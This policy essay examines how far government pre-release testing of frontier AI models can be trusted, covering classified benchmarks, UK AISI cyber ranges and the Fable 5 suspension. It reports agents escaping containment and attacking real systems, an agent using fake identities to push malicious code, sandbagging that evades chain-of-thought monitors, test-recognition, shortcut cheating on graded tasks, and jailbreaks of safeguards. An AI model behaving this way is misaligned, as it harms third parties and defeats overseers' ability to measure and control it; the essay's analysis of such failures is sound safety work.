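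Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismissed the classifier as security theatre. She argued that it has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But Morland reached his account of the hydrogen bomb without access to secrets, and in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson. A model with the same public sources might be able to do something similar, even if its training data contained no secrets.

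Khlaaf's objection does show how much depends on what models can work out. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a worst case in which frontier systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, especially by capturing the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. It also simulates a "Limited AI" future in which progress levels off, and its scenarios don't establish which outcome is more likely. Testers with clearances are much better placed than outsiders to find out. This may be a better reason for classified nuclear testing than the classifier is.

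Even a perfect classifier would remove only part of the nuclear threat. OpenAI noted that nuclear material and the equipment to enrich it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal, so most people with a correct design still couldn't build a weapon. The classifier also works only where the developer runs it. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out. Zhang and Henderson suggest that such a model's weights might be Restricted Data if people could extract weapons information from them.

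### The flaws that testers found in 2025

The fixes that companies have publicly credited to government testers seem to have depended on other skills. In July 2025 CAISI and OpenAI began looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a user. CAISI found two, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when it combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

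This case meets the conditions of detection, delivery and action very well, though its timing was less good. Early access to the product helped CAISI learn how the system worked, but CAISI red-teamed the released version, which customers were already using.

From May to August 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters. OpenAI didn't say how long each fix took, but the two teams met about once a week. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the protections substantially stronger. An attacker searching for a way past all of them would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account first.

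Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers got through by disguising harmful requests or adding false claims that misled the filters. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, but one jailbreak revealed a problem so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took or which institute made which findings, and it was still using at least one finding to make improvements when it published.

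Nothing in these accounts appears to have needed classified knowledge. OpenAI credited CAISI's success to combining traditional cybersecurity with AI security, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the team as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity. The biological tests required someone to decide which answers were dangerous, but OpenAI's own policies defined misuse for UK AISI's tests, and Anthropic gave the testers its list of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers.

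The secret information that helped testers came from the companies. OpenAI let UK AISI use models without certain guardrails, try unreleased safeguards, read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switch off some protections to test others separately. It also turned off the system that bans accounts. Anthropic showed testers how its filters scored each attempt, so they could see whether they were getting closer. UK AISI said this kind of access helped in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI pointed out that an attacker would lack these advantages. Some of the flaws the testers found might therefore have been hard to find from outside.

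These accounts probably understate what classified knowledge contributes. A fix that depended on secret intelligence would be hard to describe in a company blog post, so most published examples will be unclassified. Anthropic also credited governments with expertise in intelligence analysis and in predicting how attackers might behave, which some of the testers may have acquired in classified jobs. The companies also chose what to publish, and both wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works. Still, the fixes are real, and they show that government testers can improve a product quickly without classified information if the developer gives them deep enough access.

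### A hacking test with published results

The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers hacking, so it matters how much an open test can measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its hardest exercises used a cyber range, a simulated network that testers build for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours.

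Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the result is only weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

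With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Performance was still improving at the largest computing budget UK AISI allowed, so the result may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. It may also overstate the threat, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

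A newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. A threshold decision based on the earlier version of Mythos Preview could have been out of date within weeks.

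An open test therefore detected a large change in hacking ability, and the testers described the main limits of the evidence. Outsiders could also use the results. Epoch AI, a private research institute, compiled all the public evidence it could find on Mythos because sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The sceptics had noted, for example, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and that its release caused no catastrophe.

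Classified knowledge could help most with the question that UK AISI left open. The NSA could build a replica of a well-defended government network, include software flaws that only it knows about, and copy the methods of foreign hackers it has watched. This test might be more realistic than any public one. But UK AISI can also make its own ranges more realistic without secrets. It plans to add active monitoring and other defences, and it can do much of that with ordinary commercial products.

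### Where the expertise is

Physicists worked out the foundations of nuclear weapons openly before the Second World War, but the government has tightly controlled information about weapon design since the Manhattan Project. Congress continued the project's secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Acts as the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. A private firm can hire nuclear engineers, but it can't legally assemble a complete answer key for a test on bomb design.

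Biology is different because most of the relevant experts work in universities, hospitals and companies. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it got most of its biological tests from private bodies. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte, a private consulting firm, graded the plans. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every plan still had critical failures, but the result was close enough to Anthropic's limit that the company could not rule out the need for stricter protections.

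The same system card describes a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit, that several leading developers use. Human experts average 22.1% on it, and the Claude models of the time had already scored higher. By autumn 2026, Anthropic (2026) was treating even its small model, Haiku 5.5, as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It used only automated tests to evaluate that model in this area. The government surely has some secret knowledge of biological weapons that might help in judging unusual threats, but companies have not needed it to conclude that their models require safeguards.

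The argument from secret knowledge is only moderately strong for hacking, the field the new classified benchmark covers. Intelligence agencies know of software flaws and foreign operations that they don't disclose, but security companies and independent researchers find flaws every day without a clearance. CAISI needed a good team and access to ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI could measure Mythos Preview on networks it had built itself. Rosen and O'Brien's contributor Theo Bearman also noted that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators, though they have much of the relevant skill.

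### Secret questions

Keeping a benchmark classified also makes it harder to manipulate, even if writing the questions takes no secret expertise. Developers who know the questions can train a model on them, and the score then stops measuring the general skill. The usual worry is that the model will look more capable than it is. But if a high score would cross a danger threshold, a developer might prefer a low one, and could train the model to fail the known questions while keeping the underlying ability.

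Published questions can make a test unreliable even if developers don't cheat, because a model that can browse the internet may find the answers. OpenAI found that deep research had come across published solutions to some hacking exercises. The company responded by relying more on tests that it or a contractor had written and never put online. Those tests were private but not classified. An institute can likewise keep its questions private while publishing its methods, scores and limits, and a contract can forbid its staff to share the questions.

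Classifying a private test adds legal penalties for leaks, and it can keep the questions from the developer itself if the test runs on government computers. A contractor that depends on the developer for its next job may be less reliable at keeping them secret. Classified answers can also help show whether a model can work through a new problem. Some of Anthropic's biology tests were meant to measure this, but Claude scored well by searching the literature or recalling its training. Keeping those questions private would not have helped, because the answers were in published research. If an answer exists only in classified files, a model that produces it has probably worked it out, unless the secret has leaked.

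When a test uses classified knowledge, fewer people can write, check or repeat it. This limit is hard to avoid in tests about nuclear weapons. In tests about hacking, the government could classify only the questions that reveal a secret flaw or an intelligence source, and keep the rest private without classifying them.

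## How far a test before release can be trusted

A test before release examines one version of a model, under the conditions and in the time available to the testers. A bad result is usually reliable, because the testers have watched the model do something dangerous, but a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) advised the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies that no known evaluation can guarantee that a model will behave as intended, though some can show that it doesn't. The paper compared testing to a background check, in which the investigator looks for reasons to distrust someone.

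A clean result is more reassuring when the testers were more likely to find a danger if there was one. Suppose one model in five is dangerous in some particular way and testers never raise a false alarm. If they catch 60% of the dangerous models, about 9% of the models that pass are still dangerous. If they catch 90%, the figure is about 2%. The detection rate is hard to know in practice, because testers rarely learn about the dangers they missed.

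### Weak elicitation

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

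These results depended heavily on how long the models were allowed to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). If UK AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded most of them as failures and greatly underestimated how dangerous the model was. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore hard to interpret, because it may lack the skill or may have needed more time or better tools.

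UK AISI called the scores a minimum. It said that a larger budget, better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) or a person steering the agent could improve them. In an earlier study, UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. On the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, the same model could therefore fall on either side of a fixed threshold depending on how much computing the testers allow.

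A test can also exaggerate a danger. A setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

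Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In many hacking tests, the model has to find a hidden string of text to prove that it got in. The Decoder reports that UK AISI checked how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had found the string and caught all of them using shortcuts or forbidden actions, at rates ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A grader who looks only for the string will credit the model with a skill it may not have used, but throwing these runs out may underrate the model, since real attackers don't follow the intended route either.

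### Thirty days, and the Orange Book

Testers need time to think as well as computing time. CAISI, for instance, recognised the danger of the ChatGPT Agent flaws only after further analysis. If it had stopped a little earlier, its findings would have been falsely reassuring.

Two recent investigations suggest that a few weeks are enough to answer a narrow question if the testers have deep access, but not a broad one. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI to investigate a break-in by the company's agents. They could not question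 the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

The order allows the government at most 30 days of access before the trusted-partner release. Nobody could build another test like Zero Energy in that time, so the tests have to exist before the model arrives, and an agency that wants to use the 30 days well should spend most of its effort in the months before access begins. Running Zero Energy is cheap by comparison, since a dozen attempts by GPT-6 Astra would come to about $5,000 at the median cost.

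From the 1980s, the NSA evaluated commercial computers against a Defense Department security standard called the Orange Book. The evaluations were thorough, but they often took longer than the products stayed on the market, so buyers had trouble finding a current machine with a security rating.

A similar delay would be worse for AI. UK AISI was already publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a year-long evaluation of the older model would have described a model that many users had stopped using. A 30-day limit avoids this delay but makes the testing less thorough. It is probably a sensible length for an initial test, provided that testing continues after release, as the Commerce Department's agreements allow, and that nobody treats the initial results as certification that the model is safe.

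### Tools added after the test

A model's abilities also depend on what people connect to it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, with an appendix about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A tester who finished before the release could have studied the model thoroughly without seeing how it behaves as an always-on agent.

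OpenAI at least updated its own account. Executive Order 14409 ties government access to a model's planned release, so a new product built on a released model may not lead to another federal test. Outsiders can also add tools without the developer or the government knowing.

Testers can allow for some of this by giving a model the best tools they can find and retesting it when better ones appear, but they can't test it with tools that don't exist yet. In Zero Energy, the models built or repaired some of their own tools, which makes it even harder to determine the limits of what a tested model can do.

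### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. If it behaves better, the testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. If it does worse on questions about hacking or weapons, they will underestimate what it can do. Doing worse on purpose is called sandbagging.

Test environments can be quite easy to identify. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had placed an agent in an isolated environment, taken steps to hide where the agent was, and asked what the agent could learn. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

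One way to check whether a model has recognized a test is to read its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This method seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag without such instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it is weak evidence that a model did its best.

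OpenAI's measure also counts only the reasoning about grading and monitoring that a model puts into words. Models could recognize tests more often than the measure shows, and nobody currently has a good way to tell how much more often.

Pistillo and Stix recommend testing a model first in a controlled environment and then in realistic ones, starting with unclassified information and low stakes. If something worrying turns up, they would send the model back for closer study. They also want agencies to decide beforehand what results they expect. This helps even with models that never recognise a test, because a bad result is easier to explain away if nobody has said in advance what would count as one.

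### Rare events

Even a realistic test of a model that behaves naturally can miss something rare. In July 2026 UK AISI ran one hacking evaluation 122 times, using seven different models. Suppose that all the runs had come from one model and that nothing had gone wrong. If a bad event has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

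If an event occurs in 1% of runs, testers would miss it in all 122 runs about 29% of the time (0.99¹²² ≈ 0.29). If they see no events in 122 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 2.4%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 5%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

A rate of 2.4% is not reassuring for a model that people will use millions of times. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100 runs, testers need 299 runs. If it happens once in 10,000, they need almost 30,000. The median GPT-6 Astra run in Zero Energy cost $429. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $128,000, and almost 30,000 would cost about $12.9 million, which is more than the Commerce Department centre's annual budget. Many tests are far cheaper, but the most realistic ones tend to be long.

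According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 July runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs.

The clean records of those five models are weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged only about nine runs each, and after nine clean runs a model's true rate could still be as high as 28%, which is above the rate the testers saw from Mythos 5. The runs also weren't fully independent, which the usual formulas don't allow for. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so one agent's bad behaviour may have led to more.

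### The Astra simulation

Testers can get around the rarity problem by putting a model in a situation that makes the bad behaviour more likely. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using a simulation that touched no live systems. UK AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

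UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The zero for GPT-5.5 calls for the same caution as the clean records in July. UK AISI may have run each model 48 times, for example, which would fit the other two percentages. With that many runs, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%, about the same as Sol's, but the gap between Astra and Sol would probably not be due to chance.

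UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limit on its results. A model might behave better because the setting looks like a test, or worse because it looks like a game, so the figure could be too high or too low. UK AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. In the July runs, which took place on the live internet, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people.

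OpenAI's own simulation, which replayed 54,218 tasks of the kind its staff give to its coding agent, ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the monitoring system raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In UK AISI's test, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack.

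Both results could be right. Most of OpenAI's tasks were presumably ordinary programming, where a model has little reason to attack anyone. UK AISI gave the models it tested a hacking task, with the filters off. A rate of misbehaviour therefore describes a model in a particular situation, and is incomplete when quoted without that situation.

A small test can also miss rare events. At OpenAI's rate of about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, a tester with 122 runs would see none about 93% of the time, yet a million similar tasks would produce around 630. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

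UK AISI's approach works best for dangers testers already know about, because they have to imagine a bad behaviour before they can simulate it. The institute drew on earlier incidents and thought the method could be scaled up considerably. It called finding new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Safeguards that later fail

Developers often accept that a model is dangerous and rely on safeguards to contain it. A test of those safeguards goes out of date as attackers learn. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warned that no generative AI system was immune to misuse and that protections need continuous work. Two months later, UK AISI published an automated method for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. In October 2026, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that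 the effect might not last if someone trained the models further.

Even when a model scores high on a security test, an attacker may get through by trying repeatedly. One of OpenAI's tests measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 19% chance of getting through, compared with 98% at the older rate. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is still about 88%, and real attackers may do better because they learn from each failure. But monitoring, which this sort of score doesn't measure, may catch them long before the thousandth attempt.

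GAO's covert tests of four chatbots are a useful check on safeguards because the developers didn't know about them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that investigators got usable attack plans from each chatbot in under 12 hours. GAO chose the platforms using survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk. Investigators met refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, but got past these with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and withheld the prompts.

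The safeguards worked some of the time. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Kevin Walsh of GAO discussed more than 300 of the prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said a third had produced harmless answers, a third had led to refusals and a third had led the model to suggest something safer. For a determined user, whether some series of prompts eventually works matters much more than the average over all prompts, which would look fairly good here.

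GAO acknowledged that its few tests captured one point in time and could not support comparisons between the platforms. With one trial per platform, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that investigators had not tested every instruction and had modified some checks for safety. One attack date in the plans did not match any scheduled event, and other answers had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

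A more serious limit for judging the threat is that nobody tried to make the same plans without AI. Anthropic objected that GAO therefore had no measure of uplift, the advantage a user gains over ordinary means such as a web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. GAO's claim about the time the platforms save is therefore an informed judgement, since the tests did not measure it.

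The companies said that their safeguards had improved since the spring. OpenAI took the requests behind 325 responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify this check. Old prompts are also an easy test for a new model, because GAO's investigators would have tried something else after a refusal, and a rerun can't show whether that would have worked.

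### Tests that caused harm

Testers deliberately draw out dangerous behaviour, so people outside the test can be hurt if containment fails. In July 2026, during an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR and Redwood investigated this incident. The same month, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

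OpenAI afterwards tightened the isolation around its most capable models and began encrypting saved copies of them. Monitors now watch every Astra model that uses tools inside the company, read its chain of thought, and alert people who can stop the work. A new model has to pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it internally. OpenAI paused work that did not meet these rules. It made some of these changes because of the Hugging Face breach and others after realising how well Astra could hack.

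UK AISI also had an incident in July, though it did not involve an escape. The institute had deliberately given its agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

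The causes were fairly ordinary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible by the permitted route, but agents also misbehaved in runs where this did not happen. OpenAI noted that the prompt listed which networks were in scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. UK AISI had judged live internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected strange traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

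UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer controls over what an agent can reach. It is also introducing checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It ran all the later Zero Energy tests without internet access.

Safer tests may be less informative. Turning off the internet removes tools and information that a real attacker would have, though Zero Energy still showed a large jump in hacking ability. More importantly, an offline test can't show how an agent treats strangers online. A simulated internet can partly replace the real one, as it did in the Astra tests, but it gives a model more chances to recognise that it is being tested.

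Testing can also make theft easier. A report from RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that developers give outside evaluators widely varying levels of access and follow no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The risk is greater when testers ask for models with their safeguards removed, as American testers often do, because a thief would get the dangerous version.

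The known harm from tests so far seems small compared with what a widely available hacking model could do, and the Hugging Face breach happened in a company's own evaluation, not a government one. But even the UK AISI, which is much better funded than the federal testers, did not anticipate what its agents would do. Federal testers should expect to spend a good part of their smaller budget on containment. Testing on a classified network with no internet connection would avoid an incident like the one in July, but testers would then have to rely on a simulation to see what an agent might do online.

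## Whether a test result changes a release

A tester who finds a danger usually can't remove it, because the developer controls the model. The value of a federal test therefore depends on what makes a developer act on the findings. It might act out of self-interest, to keep government contracts, under informal pressure from officials, or because the law requires it.

Self-interest gives companies good reason to fix a flaw when the repair is cheap. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and leaving them open would have endangered its customers. Self-interest can also be enough to prompt a more expensive decision. Lyons (2026) pointed out in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic discovered Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests and withheld the model from the public without a government mandate.

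Delaying a release costs a developer money. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served for a time in the Trump administration, argued that developers have only a few months after a release to earn good margins before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that window lasts four months, a two-week delay uses up more than a tenth of it. A developer therefore has a strong reason to fix a known flaw quickly, but little reason to hold a model back while someone looks for more. Because delays are so expensive, an official who can credibly threaten one has a lot of leverage.

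Contracts also give the government leverage, but the best-known dispute over one was not about a test. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Pentagon has been trying since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It traces the conflict to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems. The dispute may well have made other developers more cooperative, but it isn't evidence that contracts make companies fix the problems testers find.

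Two releases in June 2026 are better evidence. The government used the law in one case and apparently needed only to make a request in the other.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive work.

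In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that making any model immune to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.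 The government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and previously known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, also mentioned the exploit code.

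Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

A bypass can be real yet nearly harmless, partly because of how the safeguards are designed. Anthropic's classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably innocent, and Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. A prompt that gets one of these probably innocent requests past the classifiers has bypassed them, but only to get help with routine work. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this category.

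Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right way to judge the added danger. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and strongly wanted its product back. It also compared the outputs in Amazon's report, and a weaker model that can match those might not match everything the technique could have gotten from Fable 5 with more work.

The Commerce Department let some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help, and it said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

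Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published four:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators.
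- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, let them test the repairs, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them resulted from the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks differently, writing that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a condition no tester could check.

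### A working check or a failed test

At first, the check appears to have worked in this case. Someone found a weakness, the government learned of it and acted within three days of the model's release, and the model returned with a better filter less than three weeks later.

But Amazon's researchers made the finding, on a model that was already public and that federal testers had already tested. If the bypass was serious, the earlier testing missed it. If it was as minor as Anthropic claims, the earlier testing was roughly right, and the government recalled a product over a kind of weakness that Anthropic had told everyone to expect. Either way, the earlier testing contributed little to the recall.

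Fixing the bypass probably didn't require a suspension either. Amazon already works with Anthropic on defensive security and could have reported the bypass directly. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that a developer can act on such a report within days. The suspension may have sped up the new classifier or made it stricter, but defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks. The bypass alone also doesn't easily explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, because people using a version with fewer safeguards have little need for a trick to get past Fable 5's.

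Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose bypass had led the department to stop the model. Anthropic is the only source for the testers' opinion and doesn't say whether they had formed it before 12 June.

The step between the finding and the decision seems to have failed. Officials and developers had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. For years, software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate the severity of flaws. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since started drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how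 easily others could find it.

Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. The government might have disagreed, but the two sides could then have argued about a specific score before 12 June instead of negotiating privately afterwards.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had planned an open launch, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a limited preview "at the request of the US government", in a post that the Center for American Progress quoted. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and told them which partners would take part.

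About 20 organisations with White House approval got the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a preview, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The list was not public and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

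Altman's post makes the cause of the delay unusually clear, because he said what OpenAI would otherwise have done, but it doesn't show that a test led to the delay. OpenAI said it had shown officials what the models could do, and didn't mention receiving a federal finding about them. If officials would have wanted a limited launch for any model as strong as Mythos, they learned at most from testing that GPT-5.6 was that strong, and OpenAI could have told them that.

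According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the outside evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other publicly released model it had tested in the same setting. But restricting a model to 20 customers doesn't make it cheat less, so the limited launch would be an odd response to that result. The 13 days would count as an example of testing working only if somebody learned something in that time and changed the model, its safeguards or its list of users because of it.

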